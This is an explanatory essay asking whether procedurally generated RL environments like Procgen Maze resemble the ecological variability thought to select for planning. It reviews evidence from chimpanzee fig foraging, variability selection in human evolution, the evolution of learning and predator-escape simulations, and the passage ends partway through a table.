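# Procedurally generated and open-ended training environments as analogues of ecological variability

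## How heuristics, learning and planning differ

Procedural generation means making game levels or whole tasks with a randomized algorithm instead of by hand. Artificial intelligence researchers use it to train agents on thousands of different worlds, and some have built open-ended generators, which keep producing new tasks suited to the learner with no fixed final task. Some biologists hold that changing habitats and hard-to-find food selected for flexible, planning minds. If they are right, a steady supply of new generated worlds might similarly push an artificial agent towards general-purpose planning rather than a collection of narrow tricks. Judging whether it does requires evidence about animals and networks, and a definition of planning.

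Chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire spend 85% of their feeding time on ripe fruit, according to Janmaat (2019), *What animals do not do or fail to find*. Ripe fruit is rare, and individual trees bear it at intervals of one to sixteen years. The chimpanzees search for it across a territory of at least 20 square kilometres, where they can often see only about 30 metres, according to *Developing and validating a holistic welfare assessment tool for zoo-housed great apes*.

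*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 games. In one of them, Maze, a neural network steers a mouse up, down, left or right towards a single piece of cheese. Each time the game starts, a generator draws a new maze, anywhere from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. Like the ape, the network has to find food in a place that changes, but it gets a picture of the whole place at every step, which the ape does not.

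### Terms for the training side

The network learns from reward, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives an observation (here a small colour image), takes an action and sometimes collects a reward. The network's numerical weights store the agent's policy, which is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one complete run of the game, and a level is one concrete layout. A task consists of a world, a goal and any other players.

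A network can score well on its training levels by memorising them, so researchers measure generalisation on levels or tasks held out of training. Cobbe and colleagues usually train on 500 levels of a game and then test on the full range of levels the generator can produce.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the process that selects the policy the base optimizer. In training, this is gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to increase reward. In animals, the counterpart is natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution as "an evocative analogy" but warn that it will not survive intense scrutiny.

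Gradient descent stops when training ends. From then on, the network must handle a new maze using what its weights already contain and whatever it can compute or remember during the episode.

### Four ways of coping with variety

A fixed rule that works everywhere takes the least computation. Procgen builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves no closed loops, so a mouse that keeps one paw on the right-hand wall will reach the cheese in every maze it generates, given enough time. The mouse needs to remember only which way it last moved and ignores the layout, but it walks a long way.

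An agent can instead store rules that are each triggered by a cue, such as "if the cheese is up and to the right and the way up is open, go up." It cannot store one rule per maze, because a grid of ten by ten junctions allows more than 10<sup>42</sup> loop-free layouts, so the cues have to be local features that recur from maze to maze. These rules, like the wall-following rule, are heuristics. They take little computation and link a cue to an action without working out the consequences. Hubinger and colleagues give plants as an example of organisms that run only on such rules, all selected in advance by evolution.

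Learning within a life is a different kind of resource. A chimpanzee that finds a tree full of fruit can come back to it. The simplest formal version of such learning keeps a running estimate V(s) of how much reward tends to follow from each situation s, and corrects it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, α sets the speed of learning and γ, a number below one, makes distant rewards count for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes the result as a cached value, which takes little computation to use but does not reflect changes in later situations until updates from new experience reach it. The Maze network has little need to learn within an episode. Cobbe and colleagues designed the default games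 to need almost no memory, and networks with a memory score about the same as networks without one.

Planning works out the consequences at the moment of choice. It needs a world model, that is, information that predicts what follows from each action in each state. Written as an equation, the planner solves

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

where R(s,a) is the reward for action a, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that a leads to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next situations. The planner does not have to wait for experience to correct V, because it can recompute V whenever R or P changes.

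An agent can use both learning and planning. An ape may spend years learning where the trees are and then use that knowledge to plan a morning's route. Learning is a source of information, and planning is a way of using it to make a choice.

### The definition of planning, and some awkward cases

The equation describes an ideal, and a trained network contains no labelled part that holds R or P. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define planning without requiring a separate, explicit world model. A plan is a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it meets three conditions:

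1. it forms plans;
2. it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
3. the plans influence what it does.

This definition allows any method of prediction and is close to older ones. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists describe it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. The third condition matters because a network could contain an accurate forecast of its own route that has no effect on where it goes.

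A chess endgame tablebase lists every legal position for a given set of pieces, with the result under perfect play. A program builds it by working backwards from checkmate. A player who follows it plays perfectly, but the search took place long before the game. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which holds water in without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. They argue that whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not on its behaviour alone. Still, a player who uses a tablebase to compare the results of each legal move does something that amounts to planning one move ahead. How much prediction has to happen at the moment of choice is therefore a matter of degree, and a table that maps positions directly to moves requires none.

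A thermostat senses the temperature and turns the heating on below a set point. It pursues a goal in a loose sense, and it responds at once if someone changes the goal. But it doesn't compare courses of action, so if someone opens a window, it keeps heating while the heat escapes.

An animal that returns to a remembered food patch may know where the patch lies, or it may have only a rule such as "turn right at the small hill" (Janmaat's example). Memory by itself satisfies none of the three conditions. Janmaat's better evidence is that chimpanzees left their sleeping nests earlier to eat figs, which competitors strip quickly, but only when the fig tree was far away, so they reached far and near trees at about the same hour. They seem to have considered travel time before setting out. However, a learned link between distant figs and leaving in the dark could produce the same departures. Janmaat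 grants that each observation has rival explanations but settles on planning as the simplest account of all of them together.

A network that improves when it gets more time to compute is not a pure lookup table, which would gain nothing from waiting, but it is not necessarily planning either. For example, a network could guide a mouse through a maze by spreading a signal outward from the cheese, one square per tick of computation, with the mouse moving towards the stronger signal. More ticks help until the signal reaches the mouse. If the signal passes through walls, it is only a crude distance cue, but if it follows the corridors, it predicts where each move leads and compares every route at once. That probably counts as planning, even though the network never lists a route. Bush and colleagues decoded plans from a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and those plans were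 also directions attached to squares, not lists of moves.

### What could tell the cases apart

Behaviour on familiar ground cannot separate these mechanisms, since all of them can look competent there. Psychologists have long relied on sudden changes instead.

One way to tell goal-directed action from habit is to change the goal. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. The experimenters then let them fill up on that flavour for 45 minutes and counted lever presses with no drink on offer, so that the mice could not learn anything new during the test. Mice with limited training pressed much less than they did after filling up on a different flavour, whereas habitual pressing would have continued regardless.

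The devaluation test can err in both directions. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed behaviour will pass for habit if the procedure doesn't make the outcome unattractive enough. Russek and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which behaviour produced without search passes for goal-directed. An agent can store, for each place, how often it expects to visit every other place from there, and multiply those expected visits by the current rewards. With this store, called the successor representation, the agent can adapt immediately to a changed reward without searching.

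Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained on mazes that always had the cheese in the top right 5×5 corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went past it to the top right corner. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would go to the cheese. This is good evidence that the network's goal depends on context, but it does not show whether the network plans or follows a heuristic, because a planner with the wrong goal and a heuristic that relies on an outdated cue would both end up in the corner.

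Blocking a route is a harder test, because it changes what actions lead to. In the classic version, a maze by the psychologists Tolman and Honzik, three alleys of different lengths run from a start to a feeder, and the experimenter blocks the way ahead. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* recreates this maze for simulated rats. An agent with cached values keeps trying the old route until it has relearned. The successor representation also fails many such tests, since its expected visits are based on the old paths. A planner that learns of the block can choose the right detour on its first attempt.

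de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, ran a blocked-route test on 9 rats, 18 people in virtual reality and three kinds of simulated agent, all on the same 25 layouts of a 10×10 arena with a hidden goal. Agents with cached values got stuck near the barriers. Agents that searched a tree of possible routes reached the goal most often, though they also made poor choices at first, while their model of the arena was out of date. The successor representation gave the best match to the living subjects, on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. So a rat that finds its way round an obstacle may be doing something between habit and full planning, and people, who also resembled the tree-searching agents in the early trials on a new layout, may be mixing the two.

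Giving an agent extra computing time is a more informative test if the experimenter also varies how far ahead the agent must look. An agent that searches should take longer to find a trap that is further ahead, and Bush and colleagues found this pattern in their Sokoban network.

The most direct test is to change the plan inside the agent. Mini and colleagues came close to this. They found eleven channels in the Maze network that track the cheese, and by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose. But this edit moved a goal, and a heuristic that heads for a marked spot would respond to it as readily as a planner would. To satisfy the third condition, an experimenter has to change the stored route without changing the goal, then see the agent take the new route. Bush and colleagues did this in Sokoban. Nobody can do it to a wild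 chimpanzee, so the evidence for planning in animals and in networks will never be quite the same kind.

### The argument in four premises

The case for treating generated worlds as a counterpart of a changing habitat has four premises:

1. Variability selected for flexible cognition in animals.
2. Generated training tasks vary in the relevant way.
3. Variation of that kind favours planning over heuristics.
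4. Agents trained this way do plan.

Premise 1 is a historical claim. Its best-known form is the variability selection hypothesis, in which the palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts proposes that fluctuations in habitat, more than any one habitat, selected for adaptability.

The word "relevant" in Premise 2 implies a further requirement. An animal benefits from learning only if conditions differ between lifetimes but stay stable long enough within one lifetime for experience to be useful. Maze varies a lot between episodes, but an agent has little reason to learn during one because the whole layout is visible from the first step.

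The wall-following mouse is a problem for premise 3 because endless new mazes defeat an agent that memorises layouts, but not one that follows a simple rule that works in all of them. Variety can favour planning only if it also breaks the simple general rules, or makes them so slow that prediction is worth the extra computation. There is a formal argument that sufficiently diverse tasks do this. It is relevant to when training will produce what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, a learned policy that itself searches for the options that best meet an objective.

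Experiments can test premise 4, which can be true even if the others are false. A network may learn to plan because its architecture makes planning easy or because one particular puzzle requires it, with little contribution from the variety of levels. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. If premise 1 turned out to be false, that would not change anything researchers have measured inside a network, but the argument from biology would lose its force and the case for generated worlds would rest on premises 3 and 4 alone.

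## When changing conditions favour flexible behaviour

The claim that variability selected for flexible minds grew out of an argument about human origins. For decades, palaeoanthropologists explained upright walking, stone tools and large brains as adaptations to a single habitat, the open savanna that spread as Africa dried out. Richard Potts, who directs the Smithsonian Institution's Human Origins Program, held this view when he worked at Olorgesailie, a basin in southern Kenya, in the 1980s. In *Climate and human evolution*, a 2016 interview with Climate.gov, he describes walking the hillsides past sediments from a large lake, then signs that the lake had vanished, then traces of a volcanic eruption, then the lake again, a severe drought, and the lake once more.

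The fossils did not fit a steady drying trend either, because grazers should have done best if the land had simply been turning into grassland. Zebras, elephants and pigs that specialised in grazing dominated the site but died out about half a million years ago, and smaller relatives that could change their diet outlived them. Similarly, *Theropithecus*, a large baboon with teeth worn down by grass, disappeared from most of East Africa about 500,000 years ago, while *Papio*, the common baboon, which eats almost anything, is still there.

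### Variability selection and its rivals

In *Environmental Hypotheses of Hominin Evolution* (1998), Potts contrasted his own explanation of how hominins (humans and their extinct two-legged relatives) evolved with two others. Under a habitat-specific hypothesis, such as the savanna or woodland account, one kind of setting, or a steady trend towards it, posed the same problems generation after generation. Under the seasonality hypothesis, the important variation is the kind an individual meets in its own life, such as rainy and dry months or good and bad years. Because this variation recurs, an animal can inherit an adaptation to the pattern itself.

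Variability selection concerns much larger swings, spread over hundreds of thousands of years. Over that time, a lineage's conditions vary so much that no fixed set of traits stays best. Genes that suit one habitat do well until that habitat disappears, while genes that help their carriers cope with many habitats survive each change and accumulate. If this is right, key traits should appear during periods of strong fluctuation, and hominins should turn up in an increasingly wide range of habitats. Potts also notes that climate records could mislead, because a species can follow its preferred habitat as it shifts across the map and so face the same selection pressure despite the changing climate.

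This mechanism can fail when conditions change slowly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that, for each offspring a generalist leaves, a wet-habitat specialist leaves 1.1 in a wet generation and 0.8 in a dry one. If wet and dry generations alternate, the specialists' numbers relative to the generalists' fall by 12% every two generations, and the generalists take over. But the wet–dry cycles of tropical Africa last about 20,000 years (Potts and Faith, 2015, *Alternating high and low climate variability*). With 20 years to a generation, the wet half of a cycle lasts 500 generations. By its end, specialists would outnumber generalists by more than 10<sup>20</sup> to one, so no real population would have any generalists left when the dry period began.

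Natural selection does not favour versatility because it might be useful later. The hypothesis therefore requires either that versatility carry little disadvantage or that conditions change faster than the main cycle. If the generalist were only 0.1% worse off in wet generations, its relative numbers would still be about 60% of their initial level after 500 such generations. Potts and Faith call this aspect of the model controversial, and cite experiments in which less competitive bacteria eventually won because they had more potential for further adaptation. Potts told Climate.gov that geneticists were reluctant at first to accept the idea because the mathematics of adaptation to one particular environment is so well tested.

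### The East African record

Potts and Faith asked whether milestones in hominin evolution fall in unstable periods more often than expected by chance. They defined unstable periods using astronomy rather than the fossils. The Earth's axis wobbles in cycles of 19,000 and 23,000 years, which strengthens and weakens the African monsoon, and the effect is larger when the Earth's orbit is more elongated. They used a threshold for the shape of the orbit to divide the past five million years into alternating stages of high and low variability. They focused on the eight longest high-variability stages, which each lasted more than 192,000 years and together cover 42.7% of the five million years.

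Two sets of deep-sea sediments provide a test of the prediction. Wind carries African dust into the Arabian Sea, and the variability in the amount of dust rose or fell as predicted at 53 of 60 boundaries between stages. In the eastern Mediterranean, where Nile floods leave dark layers on the sea floor, the prediction held at 37 of 59 boundaries. Conditions on land also fit, at least at Olorgesailie, where 21 of 30 large changes to the landscape over 700,000 years fell within a single unstable stage of about 200,000 years.

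For the evolutionary test, Potts and Faith used a computer to redistribute the dates of hominin milestones at random over the five million years, 5,000 times. Eight of nine first appearances of species fell in the long unstable stages. The most common result by chance was five, and the probability of eight or more was 0.024. The pattern was nearly as strong for new tool industries and migrations out of Africa, with six of seven in those stages (probability 0.041). Last appearances were close to what chance would produce, with four of seven (0.692), so the record links instability to the origin of species but not to their extinction.

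Better preservation does not explain the match, because long unstable stages make up 46% of the past 3.5 million years and 47% of the time that East African fossil assemblages cover. The small number of first appearances is a bigger worry. By a rough binomial calculation, seven instead of eight would have had about a one in ten probability of occurring by chance, so one revised date could undo the result, and Potts and Faith expect the dates to change.

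The first appearance of a species also gives little evidence of how flexible its members were, which is what the hypothesis is about. Pollen from the Nihewan Basin in northern China gives more direct evidence. Toolmakers lived there between about 1.66 and 1.36 million years ago, while the vegetation ranged from about 60% dry-grassland plants to almost entirely woodland ones. These descendants of African migrants were evidently not tied to savanna.

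### A test on other mammals

Hominin fossils are too rare for much statistical analysis, so Cohen, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Plio-Pleistocene environmental variability in Africa and its implications for mammalian evolution*, looked for the same link in large herbivores (antelopes, horses, elephants and their relatives). Andrew Cohen told the University of Arizona's news service that if variability is a significant driver of evolution, it ought to drive the evolution of other large mammals too (Stolte, 2022, *Climatic variability might not drive evolutionary change as much as previously thought*).

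One study combined 31 records of past environments, including pollen, leaf waxes, dust and soil chemistry, from 17 locations in and around Africa. To make them comparable, the researchers standardised each record, measured how widely its values spread within successive blocks of time, and averaged the spreads. Environmental variability across Africa has risen since about 3.7 million years ago, with a cycle of about 400,000 years on top of the trend.

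Cohen and colleagues compared this history with the fossil record of more than 350 kinds of herbivore from eastern Africa. Potts and Faith took the oldest known fossil of a species as its start, but Cohen and colleagues accounted for gaps in the record with a method that wildlife biologists use to estimate populations from tagged animals. A species found in the first, second and fourth periods must have been alive in the third. The frequency of such gaps shows how incomplete each period's record is, and the team corrected the rates of speciation and extinction accordingly.

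Neither rate rose with variability, although both should have if unstable periods drove evolution. Across 30 comparisons with regional and global measures of variability, the correlations averaged −0.09, and none was statistically significant. Some defenders of variability selection think it works locally, so the team repeated the test within the Turkana Basin alone, where the average correlation was −0.02.

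This is stronger evidence than the hominin milestones, because it rests on many more species and a better treatment of missing fossils. The test is still coarse, because the fossils could only be sorted into blocks of 250,000 years, which left 14 data points for eastern Africa and 12 for Turkana. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this gives low statistical power and that faster swings might still have mattered. The blocks are also about as long as the 192,000- to 328,000-year stages that Potts and Faith studied, so a single block can include parts of both a stable stage and an unstable one.

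Another limit is that the test counts new and lost species, and species can change a great deal without splitting or dying out. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether variability caused this kind of change. Hominin brain growth seems to be an example. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, cite an analysis in which 64% to 88% of the growth occurred within lineages and the rest came from some species replacing others. Counts of new and lost species would miss most of that growth. The herbivore result is evidence against the idea that instability produced new species, which the first appearances seemed to show, but it is much weaker evidence on whether instability produced flexible behaviour.

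A different challenge came in the same month from a team led by climate physicist Axel Timmermann, which simulated the past two million years of climate and matched it to the dates and locations of hominin sites. According to Science News' *How ancient, recurring climate changes may have shaped human evolution*, Timmermann thinks the results undermine variability selection, since early *Homo sapiens* often moved into places that were new to them but fairly stable. Potts replied that the simulation needs checking against long environmental records from well-studied sites before anyone draws conclusions.

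Competition between hominin species could explain bursts of new species even without any effect from climate. In *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, van Holstein and Foley (2024) tested whether the rates at which hominin species arose and died out depended on how many species already existed. Their results fit a limit on the number of species, which suggests that competition shaped these rates.

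### When learning pays

A theoretical requirement for flexible behaviour to be worth having is that conditions change between lifetimes but stay regular within one. The biologist David Stephens proposed this requirement in 1991, according to Bergman and Feldman's *On the Evolution of Learning* (1994). Change matters because it makes inherited preferences unreliable.

A hypothetical example shows why learning needs both change and regularity. An animal meets food 20 times in its life. There are two types of food, and only one is rewarding at any time. An animal with an innate preference always picks the same type. A learner picks at random the first time and then picks whichever type was rewarding at the last encounter. It always knows which type that was, because if its choice failed, the other must have been rewarding.

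If the good type stays the same for life, the learner expects half a reward from its first guess and 19 from the rest, or 19.5 in total. An animal with an innate preference that is right with probability p expects 20p, so learning does better whenever p is below 0.975. If the good type is instead drawn at random at each encounter, and is the preferred type 80% of the time, the animal with the innate preference expects 16. For the learner, the last good type matches the next one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so it expects 0.5 + 19 × 0.68, or about 13.4.

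| How the good type behaves | Innate preference | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Same for life; preference right in 80% of lives | 16.0 | 19.5 |
| Same for life; preference right in 98% of lives | 19.6 | 19.5 |
| Switches before 10% of encounters; each type good half the time | 10.0 | 17.6 |
| Random at each encounter; preferred type good 80% of the time | 16.0 | 13.4 |
| Random at each encounter; each type good half the time | 10.0 | 10.0 |

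The learner has no advantage in the last row, where the world is most unpredictable, so more variability is not always better for learning. A smarter learner could do better in the fourth row by tracking which type has been good more often, but it could never expect to earn more than the 16 that the innate animal earns without learning.

The example favours the innate animal because a learner can also be born with a preference. If the learner starts with the inherited preference, it expects 19 + p rewards in a world that stays the same for life, which is more than the innate animal's 20p for any p below one. Only the drawbacks of learning can then favour a fixed preference. In fruit flies, forming long-term memories is associated with shorter lives and fewer offspring, and cabbage white butterflies that learn better have fewer eggs. If learning reduces the animal's total by the equivalent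 of one reward, the threshold for p falls from one to about 0.947.

Potts's climate swings do not fit this condition neatly. When a half-cycle lasts 500 generations, a child grows up in nearly the same climate as its parents, and natural selection has time to adjust inherited preferences. That keeps p close to one, where learning has the least advantage. Faster change would suit the theory better. Greenland ice shows swings between mild conditions and severe cold within a century or even a decade, but Potts notes that Antarctic ice shows no such abrupt changes, so the Greenland swings may not have reached Africa.

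Moving to a new place may best fit the conditions under which Stephens would expect selection to favour learning. A family that enters unfamiliar country meets foods and dangers to which it is not genetically adapted, and these then stay much the same for the rest of its members' lives. Timmermann describes almost exactly these conditions in his account of *Homo sapiens* entering new but stable environments, which he offers as evidence against Potts.

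### Evolving learners in the laboratory

Direct tests of the theory are rare, and comparisons between living species require too many assumptions about an unknowable past. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, complained of having "few hard facts about how learning evolves". Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, describe a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change decide when learning evolves, but note that "change" means different things in different models.

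Fruit flies breed quickly enough for experimenters to control their conditions and watch them evolve. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what animals know before they learn, describes how Dunlap and Stephens paired an unpleasant taste with either a colour or an odour. Odour was the more reliable guide to the taste in some populations, and colour was in others. After 40 generations, flies from the populations with reliable odours learned about odours better than colours, and flies from the populations with reliable colours did the opposite. In UMSL (2014), a news item from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Aimee Dunlap says that a mathematical model had predicted this result.

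Unlike the fossil evidence, the experiment identifies a cause, because the experimenters varied how reliable experience was across populations. But it tests only the regularity half of Stephens's condition, showing that selection improves learning where experience is a reliable guide. It does not test how much conditions have to differ between lifetimes.

The flies also evolved to learn one kind of thing well, rather than becoming better learners in general. Other animals have similar biases. Rats easily connect a taste with later sickness, and a sight or sound with an electric shock, but have more trouble with the reverse pairings. Some birds learn more quickly to leave a place where they have just fed than to return to it, which makes sense if a visit uses up the food. Variation can therefore select for specialised learning, just as it can select for specialised bodies, if the same cues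 stay reliable while everything else changes.

### Adaptability is wider than planning

The cognitive buffer hypothesis holds that a large brain helps an animal find new responses when conditions change, and so survive changes that would kill a less inventive one. It predicts that species living in more variable places should have larger brains for their body size, and biologists have looked for this pattern by comparing species, notably birds. Such a correlation cannot show whether large brains evolved in variable places, because species that already had them may be the ones that managed to settle there. Brain size also does not show whether an animal learns faster, remembers more or plans.

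Variability selection has the same limitation because it is not specifically a hypothesis about planning. Potts and Faith define adaptability as any increase in a population's ability to endure change, thrive in new environments, spread to new habitats or respond in new ways, and they expect to find it at every level from genes and cells to social groups. Potts's list of human adaptations to variability includes large brains, but also teeth and tools that can process many kinds of food, and sociability that lets people cooperate when their survival is threatened. *Papio* baboons outlasted the grazers by eating almost anything, which doesn't require planning.

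Learning does not require planning either. The learner in the food example chooses whatever was good last time, a heuristic that requires remembering only one item. Bergman and Feldman describe a more sophisticated learner that builds a representation of its environment and uses it to predict future states. This representation comes close to a world model, and it too can only be learned if the environment follows some pattern.

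Even a perfect world model would add nothing in the food example, because the animal's choice at one encounter has no effect on the next. Change between lifetimes can make learning worthwhile, but planning is useful only when present actions affect future options, as they do when food is scattered and short-lived. A chimpanzee that walks to one fig tree moves away from the others, and competitors may have stripped those by the time it reaches them.

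## Foraging as a planning problem for animals

Variability selection depends on the habitat shifting over many generations, but foraging can be hard even in a stable habitat because of how the food is laid out. A chimpanzee in a forest that had not changed for a million years would still have to race other animals for figs. Fruit trees stand far apart, and each crop ripens briefly and then runs out. The forager sees only a small part of its range at a time and may meet a predator on the way to food.

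These difficulties recur in every generation, so natural selection can act on them consistently. There is no long stable phase in which specialists could wipe out the generalists. However, a fixed rule can also solve a problem that stays the same across generations, and selection might then favour that rule over the ability to plan.

### Fruit, leaves and brain size

The anthropologist Katharine Milton made the ecological case by comparing howler monkeys, which eat many leaves, with spider monkeys, whose diet is often 90% fruit (Discover, *Gut Thinking*). *Distribution Patterns of Tropical Plant Foods as an Evolutionary Stimulus* (Milton, 1981) argues that remembering where and when plants fruit saves a monkey from searching at random. Spider monkeys have more to gain from such a memory because fruit is patchier than leaves. Milton estimates that they draw their food from an area more than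 25 times as large as howlers do (Smithsonian Magazine, *What really made primate brains so big*), and their brains are more than twice the size of howlers' brains.

Fruit is also rich in energy. Brain tissue uses about 20 times as much energy as other body tissue, according to *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026). The paper reports that primates with more fruit in their diet tend to have larger brains for their size (a correlation of 0.415), and it treats fruit as a source of the energy that a larger brain needs. The anthropologist Alex DeCasien objected to this type of explanation in Smithsonian Magazine, arguing that having enough energy for a larger brain does not explain why one would be useful. The correlation itself is also disputed. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution* (2017) reports that the link between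 fruit and brain size disappears across mammals once group size is taken into account.

*Foraging Cognition* (Rosati, 2017) avoids this dispute by comparing species' skills directly. In one experiment, apes in African sanctuaries watched someone hide food at ten places in a large outdoor arena and later searched for it. Chimpanzees remembered the places better than bonobos, which depend less on patchy fruit in the wild. Ruffed lemurs, whose diet is more than 90% fruit, did better than three other kinds of lemur on three tests of spatial memory. Across 13 primate species, those that range further in the wild were more willing to wait for a larger reward, but they also tended to have larger bodies, so the cause is uncertain.

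Memory and patience help an animal plan, but an animal can have both without planning. They are also not always most valuable where food is scarcest. *Ecology dictates the value of memory for foraging bees* (2022) found that bumblebees with good short-term memory did especially well when food was plentiful.

### Chimpanzees that get up early for figs

Janmaat and three colleagues reported in 2014 that chimpanzees set out early for distant figs. The researchers focused on figs because more animal species eat them than eat the fruit of any other plant genus. Monkeys, hornbills and squirrels visited fig trees more often than the chimpanzees' other feeding trees, and over 11 years of records, ripe figs stayed on the tree for less time than other fruit. A chimpanzee that plans should therefore leave early for a distant fig tree, but it has no reason to hurry to a distant tree that few other animals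 visit.

The team followed five adult females in the Taï forest for a total of 275 days, during three periods when fruit was scarce. They recorded where each female slept, when she left her nest, and where and when she ate breakfast. They also drew on 46 earlier field studies to decide which other influences on departure time to include in their statistical model.

The early departures for distant figs fitted the prediction. The Max Planck Society's *The early chimp gets the fig* reports that the female chimpanzees left before sunrise on a fifth of the fig mornings. This was dangerous, because leopards hunt on the forest floor and all the females had young. For other foods, the females got up later when the tree was further away. Janmaat reports that they sometimes left up to two hours later for these foods than for figs.

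The location of the previous night's nest also fitted the plan. *The Early Chimp Gets The Fig* (Yong, 2014) reports that when a female chimpanzee was going to eat figs for breakfast, her nest lay close to a straight line between the tree where she had eaten supper and the fig tree. When she was going to eat other fruit, her nest was often off that line.

The researchers considered several simpler explanations:

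| Simpler explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The chimpanzees saw the figs | They usually could not see the tree from the nest |
| They smelled the figs | They would have left earliest for the nearest figs |
| They followed a fixed route | Janmaat never saw a female use the same pair of sleeping and breakfast trees twice |
| Weather or the presence of males set the time | Neither accounted for the pattern |
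| Late risers found the figs gone and ate something else | They did not visit any fig trees before eating other food |

Neither "leave early if the food is far" nor "leave early for figs" fits the results, because the first rule fails for other fruits and the second fails when the figs are close. Observation alone cannot rule out a learned rule that combines the type of fruit with its distance, but the position of the nests is harder to explain with such a rule. A female may sometimes have slept on the way to a fig tree only because night fell while she was walking there, but she would still have been heading for a tree she could not see.

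Five female chimpanzees from one forest are a small sample, and the researchers did not experimentally change the locations of fig trees to see how the animals would respond. Carel van Schaik, a primatologist who did not take part, told Yong that the results were "entirely consistent" with chimpanzees thinking ahead, but this does not rule out other explanations.

### Habitats where planning beats habit

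Simulations let researchers rearrange a habitat to see when planning becomes useful, which they cannot do with a real forest. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) simulated a prey animal crossing a 15×15 grid to a refuge at least 14 moves away while a predator hunted it. The predator moved about 1.5 times as fast as the prey, chasing it 75% of the time and otherwise moving at random.

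They compared two ways of choosing a route. Before every move, the planning prey used a map and an accurate model of the predator to simulate up to 5,000 possible future positions. If it considered all four directions at each step, it could look about six moves ahead. The habitual prey picked a complete route that had worked for the planner in the same habitat and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did. It became more likely to choose routes on which it had survived.

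Mugan and MacIver varied how far prey could see in an open grid, from one to five squares. Planning prey survived more often when they could see further, but habitual prey did about as well as planners at every range. The successful routes were nearly all alike and ran along the edges of the grid, away from the predator, so an animal could safely repeat an earlier one.

Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight, with 20 random layouts at each of ten levels of clutter. Planning had a clear advantage over habit only at medium levels, where obstacles filled roughly 8% to 15% of the squares (calculated from their entropy measure of clutter). They plot the survival rates without giving the size of the gap, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Planning and habit did not differ significantly when obstacles filled less than about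 5% of the squares or more than about 19%.

Planning helped little at the two extremes of obstacle density because the successful routes hardly varied. In a nearly empty grid, the edge was always the best place to be. In a very dense one, the obstacles left few ways through and limited how often the prey could survive. The habitats in between had open areas next to sheltered ones, so the best move depended on where the predator had just gone. Planning prey hid behind obstacles, sometimes stepping back and forth to stay out of sight, and lured the predator away from the route they wanted to take. Prey following a recorded route could not do this, because they would leave hiding at the same moment whether or not the predator was there.

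The layouts varied within every level of clutter, so variety alone does not explain why planning helped in some habitats and not in others. At medium clutter, planning helped even when the habitat stayed the same and only the predator's behaviour changed between attempts. The habitual prey had routes from the same layout it was crossing and still did worse than the prey that planned. An algorithm could therefore generate new open fields endlessly without ever giving a planner an advantage.

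The advantage of planning depended on eyesight as well as layout. When Mugan and MacIver limited vision to five squares or fewer in the habitats with the most varied escape routes, planners did no better than habitual prey that could see far. The planners often lost track of the predator and made fatal mistakes. The researchers use this result to help explain why planning may have evolved on land, where animals can see about 100 times further than in water. The layouts that favoured planning resembled savanna, with its patches of trees and grass.

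A third type of prey planned only when entering or crossing well-connected parts of the grid, where it had more routes to choose from, and followed habits in poorly connected parts. It survived about as often as prey that planned all the time. Planning less often saves computation, because the computation that planning requires grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, while a habit takes the same small amount each time.

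The simulation's design favored planning over habit. The planner had a perfect map and knew how the predator chose its moves, advantages no real animal has. The habitual prey could not react once it had set off. Mugan and MacIver made that choice so that both types of prey would begin with the same knowledge, but most real habits respond to cues. They did not test a rule such as "keep an obstacle between yourself and the predator", which might have closed much of the gap. They showed that planning beats replaying old routes in certain habitats, but not whether it beats good heuristics.

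### How far a simple rule can go

The marginal value theorem is a well-known example in ecology of a good foraging heuristic. An animal feeding in a tree finds less fruit the longer it stays. It should leave when its rate of finding fruit falls below the average for the whole habitat, including time spent walking between trees.

In a made-up example, every tree gives ten fruits in the first minute, then eight, six, four and two, after which it is empty. If the walk between trees takes four minutes, an animal that stays at each tree for four minutes collects 28 fruits every eight minutes, or 3.5 a minute. It should leave then, because the tree would give only two fruits in the fifth minute, which is below that average. Staying for three minutes would reduce the average to about 3.4, and staying for five would reduce it to about 3.3.

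| Walk between trees | Best time to stay | Average fruits per minute | Fruits if it stayed one minute more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 4.8 | 4 |
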